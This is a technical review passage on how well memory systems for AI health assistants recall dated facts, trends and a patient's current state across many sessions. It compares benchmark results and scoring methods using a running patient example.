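The scores on the first two tasks are not percentages of correct answers. They are F1 scores, which measure how many words an answer shares with the reference. Precision $P$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If a model answers the first example with "She sprained her wrist on 14 June 2005", the answer is correct and contains both words of the reference, "sprained wrist", so $R = 1$. But only two of its eight words match, so $P = 0.25$ and $F_1 = 0.4$. If another model answers the second example with "17 years", it is wrong but scores higher, with $F_1 = 0.5$, because one of its two words matches. A score of 33.5 could therefore come from a model that is usually right but answers in full sentences. That is quite plausible for the first task,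 where the model only has to read one consultation and doesn't need to remember anything.

MemoryART itself tries to make facts from different visits easier to find together. It keeps recent turns in a working memory and an editable patient profile in a semantic memory. Its episodic memory groups related events into episodes. For each new event $x$, the software calculates a score against every stored event $x_i$:

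$$T_i = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma^{(k)}\, \mathrm{Sim}^{(k)}\!\left(x^{(k)}, x_i^{(k)}\right)}{\alpha + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert x_i^{(k)} \rVert_1}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of attributes, such as a summary of the event and the people involved, and $\gamma^{(k)}$ is the weight of attribute $k$. The denominator offsets the advantage of events with larger numbers in their vectors, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The software then compares the new event with the episodes that contain the best matches. It adds the event to an episode that is similar enough, or starts a new one if none is. Nora's first dose and her dose increase might share an episode, while her father's amlodipine could start another because it involves a different person.

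Dai and colleagues report that MemoryART scored 14.88 F1 points higher than the best earlier memory system on questions across dialogues. They describe MediLongChat as having 20 to 30 dialogues and over 100,000 tokens per patient, about twice the length Hu and colleagues give. The two papers probably used different versions, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Some of the gain could also come from shorter answers, which score higher on F1.

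*MedLoCoMo* provides a check on F1 because it also scores the same answers with a judge, a language model that compares each answer with the reference and decides whether it is correct. Each session in this benchmark covers one hospital admission. Half of the 17,892 questions concern a single admission and half concern several, and a third of each half have no answer in the record. The questions about one admission usually ask for a reason, such as which condition led doctors to step up a patient's antibiotics, so they test more than recall of a single slot.

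The table shows five of the 13 models, scored only on questions that have an answer.

| Model | One admission: F1 | One admission: judge | Several admissions: F1 | Several admissions: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 28.2 | 88.4% | 14.1 | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 40.4 | 80.8% | 11.8 | 31.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.8 | 72.1% | 17.9 | 44.6% |
| Gemma3-27B | 24.2 | 44.0% | 14.6 | 23.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 14.9 | 37.2% | 5.6 | 12.9% |

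GPT-5.1's answers about one admission had an F1 score of 28.2, but the judge accepted 88.4% of them. The models also ranked differently by F1 than by the judge's ratings, with Qwen3.5-27B well ahead of GPT-5.1 on F1. The low F1 scores in MediLongChat are therefore weak evidence that models can't recall facts from a consultation.

The drop from one admission to several is more convincing, because it appears in the judge's marks for all 13 models. GPT-5.1 didn't simply run out of space, since it can read 400,000 tokens at once and the longest history has about 157,000. But the questions about several admissions are also harder in themselves. They cover how a condition progressed, how two admissions compare and how often something happened, and GPT-5.1 got 45.1%, 35.7% and 34.1% of these right. MedGemma-27B, the medical version of Gemma3-27B, did worse than the original on both kinds of question.

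MedLoCoMo contains little about exact timing. Many diagnoses in the hospital records have no reliable time within a stay, so the software placed them near discharge. The question writers avoided anything that depended on those invented times. Questions about progression rely mainly on the order of admissions.

Adding memory to Gemma3-27B raised its accuracy on answerable questions from 33.9% to 42.6% with a version of Mem0, and to 41.3% with BM25. BM25 retrieved whole admissions and did slightly better when the answer was in one of them (55.1% against 52.5%). Mem0 retrieved short, dated facts and did much better on questions about how a condition had progressed (45.8% against 35.4%). This may be because short facts from many admissions fit into the model's context together. But Mem0 did worse on questions about how often something had happened (21.4% against 25.8%), perhaps because missing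 even one occurrence makes the count wrong.

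## Can assistants say when something happened?

Memory systems answer questions about time less accurately than questions about single facts. With GPT-5.1, all 13 systems in MedMemoryBench scored lower on temporal (TLA) questions than on exact facts, and the best temporal score was 43.0%. The dialogue usually contains enough information to work out a date, but the date may appear far from the event in the text, or the patient may only have said "last week".

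The word "temporal" covers at least four tasks, and a system can manage one and fail another.

| Task | Question about Nora | What the software needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dating an event | When did her dose go up? | The date of one event |
| Saying what happened on a date | What was her dose on 25 May? | The record that applied on that day |
| Ordering events or timing the gap between them | How long did she take 10 mg? | Two dates |
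| Describing a trend | How has her blood pressure changed since March? | Several values, each with its date |

MedMemoryBench's TLA questions cover the first two tasks, and ClinTraceBench has a task on trends. Questions about order and duration are more common in tests that use everyday conversation.

### From "two weeks ago" to a date

If Nora says "two weeks ago" on 2 June, counting back from the session date gives 19 May, which is only a day off. The error can be much larger if the software stores her words without the session date. When Nora asks on 1 December about the increase, the reader may count back from that day and answer 17 November, two months after she stopped taking the drug.

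In MedGraph, the language model that extracts facts from each session also dates them. Zhang and colleagues instruct it to use the session date to convert phrases like "two weeks ago" and "last month" into calendar dates. For long-standing history, it gives only the year, written as 1 January of that year. If it can't work out a date, the software uses the session date. These rules give every fact a date, but they can make a rough guess look like an exact date.

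An assistant that stores only session dates puts the dose increase on 2 June, so it is also wrong about how long Nora took each dose.

| Question | Correct answer | Answer from session dates |
|---|---|---|
| How long did she take 10 mg? | 71 days | 84 days |
| How long did she take 20 mg? | 118 days | 105 days |

It can also put events in the wrong order. Suppose Nora had told the assistant on 25 May that she felt dizzy that morning. Blood pressure drugs can cause dizziness, especially after a dose increase. The dizziness came five days after her increase, so a doctor would consider a link. If the increase were dated by session instead of by event, the dizziness would appear to come eight days before it, which would seem to rule the link out.

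### Scores on MedMemoryBench

Wang and colleagues tell the reader to give dates in the form 2024-01-15, or to describe the event briefly if the question gives the date and asks what happened. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4, then compares the answer with the reference. It accepts dates in a different format, such as "January 1, 2024" for "2024-01-01", but both must refer to the same point in time. The instructions make no allowance for an answer that is one day off.

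The table shows the results in the Efficient setting. The last column shows how much of the information needed for these questions each system retrieved, according to a judge.

| Memory system | Correct with GPT-5.1 (%) | Correct with Qwen3-235B (%) | Needed facts retrieved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 43.00 | 29.50 | 75.0 |
| MemRL | 43.00 | 32.50 | 66.0 |
| Letta | 40.74 | 53.30 | 38.5 |
| Dialogue in context, up to 128,000 tokens | 40.26 | 42.50 | – |
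| LightMem | 35.75 | 28.78 | 68.5 |
| A-Mem | 27.00 | 18.75 | 38.0 |
| MIRIX | 25.25 | 34.00 | 52.0 |
| GraphRAG | 23.21 | 26.20 | 32.1 |
| Embedding retrieval | 20.75 | 32.25 | 69.2 |
| Mem0 | 20.50 | 22.75 | 63.0 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 18.70 | 15.67 | 44.0 |
| REMem | 18.00 | 23.20 | 54.0 |
| BM25 | 12.70 | 22.00 | 45.0 |

The margin of error is again about five points either way, so the top four with GPT-5.1 are effectively tied. The order also depends on the model. Letta gained almost 13 points with Qwen3-235B and MemOS lost more than 13, the reverse of what happened on exact facts.

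Embedding retrieval found 69.2% of the needed facts but led to correct answers on only 20.75% of the questions. Mem0 shows a similar gap. One possible reason is that the retrieval judge only checks whether the text covers the core meaning of a fact, so a passage about the right event might pass without its date. Embedding retrieval also splits the dialogue into chunks, which could make this worse. Most sessions are long enough to fill three chunks, so if the date is only at the top of the session, the model answering the question may receive the second or third chunk without a date. Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

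It is also unclear how often TLA questions test the difference between event dates and session dates. Wang and colleagues define them as asking when something happened, but Zhang and colleagues, who worked with the same questions, describe them as asking when an event was recorded or what was recorded on a given date. If many are of the second kind, a system that stores only session dates could do well on them and still give the wrong date for Nora's dose increase.

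### Why search by similarity misses dates

The two kinds of TLA question cause different problems for a search. "When did Nora's dose go up?" describes the event, so embedding search has a good chance of finding the June session. The answer then depends on whether the retrieved text includes the date.

"What was Nora's dose on 25 May?" is harder. Every passage about her dose is close in meaning to this question, and only the date identifies the right one. Embedding search doesn't measure time separately, so it can't reliably rank a passage from May above one from March. *TempRetriever* (2025) gives the example of two questions about a US president's key policies, one about the current president and one about 2022. The questions are nearly the same in meaning but need documents from different years. *TEMPS* (2026) also describes searches that return documents on the right subject but from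 the wrong time.

Keyword search can match a date only if it is written the same way in the question and the text. "20 May", "2024-05-20" and "yesterday" can refer to the same day but have no word in common. BM25 may also match the number in "20 May" to the one in "20 mg".

Nora's question has a further difficulty, which is that nobody mentioned 25 May in any of her sessions. To answer it, the software has to find the dose whose period includes that day:

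$$\text{start date} \le \text{25 May} < \text{end date}.$$

The 20 mg dose meets this condition because it started on 20 May and ended on 15 September. A program can easily make this comparison if it has stored both dates, but a similarity score can't replace the comparison.

### LongMemEval and searching by time

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to combine similarity search with a comparison of dates. Its benchmark has 500 questions about everyday conversations between a user and an assistant, covering five abilities: recalling a stated fact, combining facts from several sessions, keeping up with changes, reasoning about time, and abstaining. Each question has its own history of about 115,000 tokens, or about 1.5 million in a longer version. The current release has 133 questions about time, which according to *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) involve order, duration, relative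 time or evidence from a particular period.

People wrote the questions and the facts needed to answer them, and a language model worked those facts into conversations about other topics. For example, a user who bought a car last month might mention it only while asking about insurance. Editors then made the wording more natural, especially references to time, which the model tended to phrase too formally.

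In a small pilot in August 2024, ChatGPT with GPT-4o answered 57.7% of 97 questions correctly from memory. When GPT-4o read the same conversations all at once, it answered 91.8% correctly. Wu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's memory tended to overwrite important information as the chat went on.

Their method for temporal questions has four steps:

1. When the software stores a piece of conversation, it also stores the dates of the events in it.
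2. When a question arrives, a language model works out which period it refers to. For "Which restaurant did you recommend last weekend?", that would be two days.
3. The software discards everything outside that period.
4. It ranks what remains by similarity to the question.

This raised recall, the share of the needed evidence among the top results, by an average of 6.8% when the software stored whole sessions and 11.3% when it stored single rounds (one user message and the reply). These are relative gains, equal to about 4.6 and 5.9 percentage points. The gain for rounds varied widely. In the best case, where the index included extracted facts and the search returned ten results, recall rose from 55.0% to 72.2%. Without the extracted facts, it fell from 49.9% to 49.5%.

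The gains also depended on a strong model for the second step. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o for the main results. When they replaced it with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, recall fell in seven of eight comparisons. The smaller model often missed or invented time references, and a wrong time period can cause the software to discard the right passage before ranking begins.

LongMemEval marks durations more leniently than MedMemoryBench marks dates. Under its instructions, which *StateTree* (2026) reproduces, the judge should accept an answer of 19 days if the correct one is 18. An assistant that used "two weeks ago" to work out how long Nora stayed on her first dose would therefore get credit for answering 70 days when the correct answer is 71.

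### What later systems did with the idea

Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dialogue Time*, built their memory system around the difference between event dates and session dates. In their example, a user talks on 28 May about a trip on 29 May, and the system files the trip under 29 May. It also groups related facts into monthly summaries so it can answer questions about something that lasted for weeks.

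When a question refers to a period $T_q$, the system sorts each memory $m$ by two values in order:

$$\left(\mathbb{1}[\tau(m) \in T_q],\ \mathrm{sim}(m, q)\right).$$

The first value is 1 if the memory's date $\tau(m)$ falls in the period and 0 if it doesn't. The second is the memory's similarity to the question, which only orders memories with the same first value. The system drops summaries outside the period but keeps the original conversation as a candidate, so a mistake about the period matters less than in Wu and colleagues' method.

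This system scored 69.9% on LongMemEval's temporal questions, compared with 39.9% for plain retrieval and 47.4% for A-Mem, the best of the earlier systems. Plain retrieval correctly answered 90.0% of the questions about facts a user had stated in a single session, so its problem was mainly with time. Using a stronger model to write the answers didn't solve this either. When Su and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro with the same memories, the temporal score fell to 60.9%, while with Gemini 3 Flash it rose slightly to 71.4%.

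Many phrases don't give an exact date. *Chronos* (Sen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) stores the earliest and latest times when each event could have happened. If Nora said "a couple of weeks ago" on 2 June, for example, the software might store 12 to 26 May, and a search for 20 May would find the event. The software couldn't give the exact day, but it wouldn't have stored a false one.

Chronos keeps these events in one calendar and the original conversation in another, and a model can search both several times before it answers. The best version scored 95.6% overall on LongMemEval. According to Sen and colleagues, the event calendar accounted for a 58.9% gain over the baseline, while the other components each accounted for 15.5% to 22.3%.

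These scores probably overstate how well the same systems would do with a patient. Most of the sessions in a LongMemEval history are unrelated to the question, so the relevant ones stand out. But a patient with high blood pressure may mention a reading twice a week for a year, and the system then has to find the right one among a hundred similar passages.

### A blood pressure reading from 20 March

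In one MedMemoryBench example of this problem, the assistant must give a patient's blood pressure from the record of 20 March 2024. The correct answer is 160/95 mmHg, from a visit to an emergency department. The patient had also measured their blood pressure at home on other days, mostly getting 145–155 over 88–92.

Zhang and colleagues found that embedding retrieval returned the home readings from other days, and the reader then answered that the records contained no blood pressure for 20 March. Mem0, MemOS and REMem also failed, but LightMem and MedGraph answered correctly.

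MedGraph stores dated facts, and links successive readings of the same measurement into a chain. When a question contains a full date with a year, the software does two extra things. It reads each relevant chain as of that date, taking the latest measurement up to then. It also looks up the patient's other records from that date and adds up to 12 of them to the evidence, along with up to four diagnoses or medications that applied at the time. For this question, the reader received the following:

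| Source of the evidence | Date | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure chain | 2 March | Home readings, mostly 145–155/88–92 |
| Heart rate chain | 20 March | 88, at the emergency visit |
| Date lookup | 20 March | Other records, including a negative troponin test (a blood test for heart damage) |
| Original dialogue from the visit | 20 March | Blood pressure 160/95 |

The blood pressure chain didn't supply the answer, because its latest reading up to 20 March was from 2 March. The software used the date to find other measurements from the emergency visit, and the original dialogue stored with one of them included the 160/95 reading. If MedGraph had kept only its extracted facts, it would probably have failed too. The dates on the evidence also helped the reader see that the home readings were from a different day.

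On all the test's temporal questions, MedGraph scored 68.4% and MemOS, the best of its five rivals, scored 50.3%. These percentages are consistent with 121 and 89 correct answers out of 177 questions. When a smaller Qwen model both built the memory and answered the questions, MedGraph scored 68.9% and the best rival, embedding retrieval, scored 41.2%.

Most of the improvement came from storing dated facts. With GPT-5.1, a BM25 search scored 27.7% on the raw sessions and 54.2% on MedGraph's extracted facts. The rest of MedGraph's retrieval, including the date lookup, added another 14 points. The lookup works only when a question includes an explicit date with a year, so "What was my dose in late May?" wouldn't trigger it, and neither would a question that asks for the date of an event.

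The 68.4% isn't directly comparable with the 43.0% that MemOS and MemRL scored in Wang and colleagues' test. Zhang and colleagues used ten patients and the Mixed setting, and they got much higher TLA scores than Wang and colleagues did for some of the same methods.

### Describing a trend

To describe a trend, an assistant needs at least two values and their dates. Suppose Nora's potassium was 4.2 mmol/L in March and 4.9 in June. Lisinopril can raise potassium, so her doctor would want to know about the increase. An assistant that has kept only the June value can't report it.

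ClinTraceBench tests this in its trend task, T2. One question asks how, and how strongly, a patient's potassium changed between two dates ten months apart. Given the full dialogue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered that it had decreased weakly, while Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that it had been stable. The table shows the percentage of T2 questions each model answered correctly.

| What the model received | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o-mini | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
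|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 38 | 26 | 35 | 47 |
| Five closest visits | 35 | 27 | 43 | 43 |
| Table of events by visit | 30 | 21 | 29 | 41 |
| Mem0 | 33 | 30 | 35 | 39 |
| A-Mem | 33 | 32 | 37 | 38 |
| Summary of about 500 tokens | 26 | 33 | 32 | 34 |
| Last visit only | 33 | 35 | 18 | 35 |
| No history | 17 | 33 | 0 | 30 |

Wang, Zhao and Zhao argue that Mem0 and A-Mem do badly because they never store the pairs of values from different visits needed to answer a trend question. The 500-token summary is short of space here too, but doubling its length in a smaller test didn't consistently improve accuracy on trends and similar tasks.

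The scores of 30% to 39% for Mem0 and A-Mem don't contradict this, even though they are close to the scores for the full dialogue. A model can get about a third of these questions right without the values it needs, and the two memory systems did little better than that. Three of the four models got 33% to 35% from the last visit alone, which can't show how a value changed between visits. GPT-4o-mini got 33% with no history at all, more than it got from the full dialogue. The clearest evidence that the missing values matter is that Sonnet scored eight or nine points higher with the full dialogue than with either memory system.

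Trend scores stay low even when every value is kept. With the table of events, the models found about 90% of single lab values. At that rate, if each lookup were independent, they would find two values about 81% of the time and five values 59% of the time. The best trend score with the table was 41%, so most of the errors must come after the model has found the numbers. Some may be disagreements about the size of a change, since the published potassium question doesn't define how small a change has to be to count as "weak" or "stable".

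## Can assistants report the patient's current condition?

In December, the correct answer to "What does Nora take for her blood pressure now?" is still "nothing", because her doctor stopped the lisinopril in September. Software could find that answer by taking the newest entry about her treatment, but only if Nora reports each change once, in order and soon after it happens. Patients often repeat themselves, remember things late, or talk about what a doctor might do next.

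### Why the last mention may not be the latest state

Suppose Nora has another session on 20 October. The table lists four things she might say and what goes wrong if the software treats her last mention as her current state.

| What Nora says on 20 October | Answer from the last mention | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A late report: her doctor raised her lisinopril to 20 mg in May, which (in this version) she forgot to mention in June | She takes 20 mg | She takes nothing |
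| A plan: her doctor may start her on losartan next month | She takes losartan | She takes nothing yet |
| An old result: she reads out her potassium from June, 4.9 mmol/L, although a September test gave 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| A new reading: her blood pressure was 138/85 this morning, after 150/92 last week | 138/85, with 150/92 deleted | 138/85 is the latest, and 150/92 is still true for last week |

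Let $s(f)$ be the session date of a fact $f$, and $d(f)$ its event date. The last mention is the fact with the latest $s(f)$. The state on day $t$ is instead

$$f^*(t) = \arg\max_{f \in F_t} d(f),$$

where $F_t$ contains only events that had really happened by day $t$.

Sorting by event date fixes the problems with the late report and the old potassium result, provided the software gets the dates right. A date isn't enough for the losartan plan, because Nora may not start the drug next month. The software has to store it as a plan until she says she has started. One good reading doesn't show that her blood pressure is under control, so a useful answer would cover several recent values.

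Zhang and colleagues designed MedGraph to pick the latest measurement by event date, but for drugs and diagnoses it treats the last recorded entry as current. They warn that a late report or a planned change can therefore replace the real current state, although plans carry the label "planned".

### Marking a description of the patient's state

Wang and colleagues tell the reader to briefly describe the patient's most recent status and, where necessary, important changes. Claude Sonnet 4 again acts as the judge, comparing the description with the reference answer. An answer fails if it gives an outdated status, contradicts the reference, leaves out key information or says "I don't know".

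The judge also has to give zero to lucky guesses, meaning answers that match the reference but look like general medical knowledge, such as "stable on treatment". But the judge is given only the question, the reference answer with an explanation, and the assistant's answer. Without the memories the reader received, it has to infer from the wording whether the answer came from memory. "Nothing, since your doctor stopped the lisinopril in September because of your cough" would pass easily. "Nothing at the moment" is just as correct, and the reader may have found it in the right memory, but the judge could mark it as a guess.

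These are the results in the Efficient setting:

| Memory system | Correct with GPT-5.1 (%) | Correct with Qwen3-235B (%) | Needed facts retrieved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue in context, up to 128,000 tokens | 76.62 | 64.00 | – |
| Letta | 68.52 | 60.00 | 20.1 |
| MemOS | 66.00 | 46.00 | 30.9 |
| LightMem | 58.00 | 62.00 | 18.6 |
| REMem | 56.00 | 38.75 | 21.3 |
| Embedding retrieval | 55.00 | 59.50 | 37.0 |
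| MemRL | 55.00 | 42.00 | 35.1 |
| Mem0 | 53.50 | 58.00 | 18.1 |
| A-Mem | 52.00 | 59.50 | 19.0 |
| GraphRAG | 46.43 | 47.80 | 13.9 |
| BM25 | 45.50 | 48.50 | 31.5 |
| MIRIX | 44.50 | 29.24 | 42.5 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 31.00 | 33.55 | 26.4 |

With only 195 questions, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the systems that scored between 52% and 58% are effectively tied. Both models scored highest when they read the dialogue directly, even though the context could hold only part of a year's dialogue. This is possibly because the model receives the old and new statements in their original order, and no software has rewritten or merged them.

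### Why status scores are higher than date scores

With GPT-5.1, all 13 systems did better on status questions than on temporal questions, often by a wide margin. Mem0 scored 53.5% on status questions, compared with 20.5% on temporal questions. This is surprising, because most systems retrieved much less of what they needed for status questions. Mem0 found only 18.1% of the needed facts for status questions, compared with 63.0% for temporal questions.

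Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the way they measure retrieval probably accounts for part of it. A question about how Nora's treatment has changed depends on the start, the increase and the stop. A system that retrieves only the stop finds a third of the needed facts, but its answer may still be marked correct if the reference answer focuses on her current condition.

Repetition probably also helps. A patient with diabetes mentions the current treatment in session after session, so the assistant can find the answer in many passages, while the date of a clinic visit may come up only once. Marking is also more lenient than for dates, because a judge can accept a description in different words.

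Status questions aren't always easier than temporal ones, though. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.1, MedGraph scored 61.0% on status questions and 68.4% on temporal ones, while embedding retrieval scored 42.0% and 46.3%. MedGraph dates every fact, so its results suggest that much of the usual gap comes from memories that lack dates.

### A dose cut that never happened

One status question in MedMemoryBench is about a patient's current dose of sertraline, an antidepressant. It includes the false premise that he cut the dose to 25 mg a day on his own three months ago. His records contain no such cut, and he takes 50 mg every morning.

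Four of the five rival systems that Zhang and colleagues tested (embedding retrieval, MemOS, LightMem and REMem) led to the wrong answer, 25 mg. Embedding retrieval and MemOS had found the patient's statement that he took 50 mg every morning and had kept taking it, but it was in the middle of a longer text and nothing marked it as current. The fifth system, Mem0, had stored a short note that he currently takes 50 mg, and its reader answered correctly.

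MedGraph supplied an entry labelled as the current state, which it had recorded on 12 March 2024. It also supplied a warning that sertraline interacts with rasagiline, a drug for Parkinson's disease, and told the patient not to change the dose without consulting his doctor. The reader answered 50 mg and added that the reduction didn't appear in the records.

The question is slightly unfair. It begins with "if", so a model could read it as a hypothetical, which would make 25 mg a reasonable answer. A real patient who mentions a dose cut may also be reporting something new. The safest reply would probably give the recorded dose and ask whether he has changed it.

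### Questions about states that have changed

Zhang and colleagues also compared the systems on 204 questions about changed states. These were their 100 status questions plus 104 multiple-choice and advice questions in which the trap is a state or dose that has changed.

| Memory system | Correct on changed-state questions (%) |
|---|---|
| MedGraph | 60.3 |
| Mem0 | 55.4 |
| MemOS | 53.4 |
| LightMem | 52.9 |
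| Embedding retrieval | 49.0 |
| REMem | 35.8 |

MedGraph answered ten more questions correctly than Mem0, a difference that could be chance. Its lead comes entirely from the multiple-choice and advice questions, where the percentages imply that MedGraph got about 62 of 104 right and Mem0 about 50. On the status questions, Mem0 got 63 right and MedGraph 61. A clear record of the current state may help the reader more when it has to give advice than when it only has to report that state. But MedGraph also gives the reader a patient profile with every question, which could explain the same result.

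How the software stored the facts made a clearer difference. A BM25 search got 55.4% of the 204 questions right when it searched MedGraph's extracted facts, and 42.6% when it searched the raw sessions.

Zhang and colleagues then examined the 39 status questions that MedGraph got wrong:

- **One** came from the stored state. A patient had repeated an old lab value in a later session, and the software dated it as a new measurement and treated it as current. This is the same mistake as with Nora's potassium.
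- **Eight** weren't memory errors. The judge had rejected four correct answers, and the other four were disagreements with the reference answer.
- **Thirty** were errors in retrieving the evidence or in reading it. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many were of each kind.

Only one error came from the stored state, which is encouraging. But the benchmark may contain few status questions that depend on late reports and plans, so this result doesn't show that MedGraph handles them safely.

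### Noticing a change and acting on it

Patients don't always say when an old fact is no longer true. If Nora said "I picked up my first box of losartan today, and I hope this one doesn't make me cough", a person would understand that losartan had replaced the drug that caused the cough. A program that searches for words like "stopped" would miss the change.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of change in everyday conversations. The researchers used language models to write 400 scenarios, which people reviewed and edited. Each scenario has an old statement and a later one that makes it invalid without saying so. The researchers expanded both statements into conversations and placed them among unrelated ones, for a total of up to 150,000 tokens.

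In some scenarios, the new statement directly replaces the old information. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, the new statement affects something it doesn't mention. If a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg, the assistant shouldn't suggest a cycle route that week, even though nothing in the second conversation refers to cycling.

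Each scenario comes with three queries, which makes 1,200 in total. For the cyclist they are:

| What the query tests | Query | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the change | Does the user still cycle to work? | Recognises that the injury has changed this |
| Rejecting a false assumption | The user rides every day, so can you plan the bike's maintenance? | Points out that the user isn't riding now |
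| Acting on the change | Can you suggest a commute for this week? | Suggests something other than cycling |

A language model judged the answers, and its judgements matched human ones 95.8% of the time. The table below averages results across the direct and knock-on scenarios. All the memory systems in it used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Model or memory system | Noticing (%) | Rejecting (%) | Acting (%) | Overall (%) |
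|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 10.3 | 0.5 | 14.3 | 8.3 |
| CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Models often detected a change but failed to act on it. Qwen3.5-27B detected 59% of the changes when asked directly but accounted for only 31% when making a suggestion. False assumptions were the hardest to handle. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without added memory, rejected only 22% of them, which is consistent with the sertraline result. Knock-on changes were also harder to detect than direct ones. Gemini detected 92% of the direct changes and 69% of the knock-on changes.

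These models all came out by March 2026, and newer ones may do better. Still, a benchmark that only tests whether a model notices the patient's current state would not measure whether the model acts on it.

Chao and colleagues examined why LightMem failed. For the queries about noticing a change, its search returned the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but 56.1% of the answers in those cases were wrong. For queries with a false assumption, 99.0% of the answers were wrong even when the search had returned the new evidence. The errors began when LightMem stored the new statement. It found the old statement in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of these old entries as needing an update. The old and new facts then both stayed in memory, with nothing to show which one applied.

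Chao and colleagues designed a prototype called CUPMem to fix this. When new information arrives, a language model decides whether each related memory is still valid, is out of date, needs a new value, or has become uncertain. The software also searches for related memories in other areas of the user's life, so a leg injury can lead it to check memories about the commute. When a question assumes something out of date, the software blocks that assumption before the model answers.

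With the same small model, the CUPMem prototype raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from noticing changes and rejecting false assumptions. CUPMem scored 37.5% on acting, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system. Chao and colleagues designed both the test and the prototype, so CUPMem may work better on these scenarios than on a patient's history.

### A score that penalises outdated facts

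An answer can contain every current fact and still be dangerous because it also includes an outdated one. If someone asks for Nora's medicines and the assistant lists all the correct ones plus lisinopril, which she no longer takes, the answer will get full marks on a test that only checks whether her current medicines are included.

*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduced a score that takes this into account. Its benchmark, Memora, simulates the conversations of ten invented people with an assistant over a week, a month or a quarter. A quarter contains about 2,000 sessions per person. The simulator records each time a person adds, changes or withdraws a piece of information, so the researchers know what is valid at any point.

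Each question has two checklists. One lists the current facts that the answer must include, and the other lists the outdated facts that it must leave out. Three language models vote on every item. Let $\text{MPA}$ be the share of required facts that the answer includes, and $\text{FAA}$ the share of outdated facts that it leaves out. The forgetting-aware score is

$$\text{FAMA} = \max\bigl(0,\ \text{MPA} - \lambda(1 - \text{FAA})\bigr), \qquad \lambda = \frac{N_{\text{forget}}}{N_{\text{presence}} + N_{\text{forget}}},$$

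where $N_{\text{presence}}$ and $N_{\text{forget}}$ are the lengths of the two checklists.

Suppose Nora takes vitamin D, iron and a hay fever tablet in December, and the assistant lists all three plus lisinopril, which she has stopped taking. Then $\text{MPA} = 1$, $\text{FAA} = 0$ and $\lambda = 1/4$, so the answer scores 0.75. If she took nine things and the assistant made the same mistake, $\lambda$ would be $1/10$ and the score would be 0.9. This may be reasonable for film recommendations, but it is too lenient for a medication list, because adding a stopped drug is just as dangerous when the rest of the list is long.

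Even so, the penalty changed the results considerably. Uddin and colleagues added up the scores for three tasks (remembering, reasoning and recommending), so the maximum is 300. A-Mem's score before the penalty barely changed between the one-week histories (118.0) and the three-month histories (118.6), but its penalty for outdated facts rose from 9.1 to 37.9. On the one-month histories, A-Mem and another system, MemoryOS, scored higher than a third, Nemori, before the penalty, but Nemori ranked first after it.

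The researchers also read 75 wrong answers from the best memory system for each task. Of the 25 wrong recommendations, 16 were based on outdated information. For example, the assistant suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. In the remembering task, most errors were omissions. An assistant that lists a patient's current medicines and gives advice based on them could make either kind of mistake.

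### When the newer statement is wrong

A memory system could avoid many stale facts by always preferring the newer statement, but sometimes the newer statement is the mistake. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, tested both situations. They simulated 12 users over four years, with an average of 52 sessions, 204,000 tokens and 124 questions each. The questions cover three kinds of conflict:

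- **Changed facts:** the user moves house or changes jobs, and the newer statement is correct.
- **False contradictions:** the user's birthplace or education can't have changed, but a later session gives a different one. The original statement is correct.
- **Conditional facts:** the user likes coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. Both statements are correct, and the system has to remember when each applies.

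The researchers asked each question right after the session that created the conflict. They also checked whether the top three memories the system retrieved included the one with the correct answer.

| Memory system | Changed facts: correct (%) | Changed facts: right memory retrieved (%) | False contradictions: correct (%) | Conditional facts: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 49.7 | 78.4 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
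| Memobase | 40.6 | 59.3 | 41.7 | 24.3 |
| Letta | 39.6 | 53.9 | 22.2 | 84.4 |
| MemOS | 37.9 | 55.5 | 43.8 | 84.5 |
| A-Mem | 36.0 | 52.1 | 26.4 | 71.2 |
| Mem0 | 12.2 | 20.0 | 19.4 | 76.7 |

LangMem was the best at following real changes and tied for worst at resisting false ones, as one would expect from a system that favours new statements. Its results again show that retrieval isn't enough, since it found the right memory for 78.4% of the changed facts but under half of its answers were correct. MemOS had the best average across the three kinds of conflict, though one of the paper's authors, Zhiyu Li, also led the work on MemOS.

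The scores understate how hard the false contradictions are. A system can tell that a person has only one birthplace, but it often can't tell which of two conflicting statements is wrong. A patient who says "I'm allergic to penicillin" and later says "I've never had a drug allergy" may be correcting an old error or forgetting a real reaction. The best response is often to keep both statements and ask the patient. In separate questions, Tao and colleagues asked the systems whether the history contained contradictory information, and no system answered more than 25% of them correctly.

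Mem0 scored 12.2% on changed facts, which is hard to reconcile with its good results on Zhang and colleagues' status questions. The two tests used different language models, conversations and questions, so a system's score for keeping up with changes in one test may not predict its score in another.

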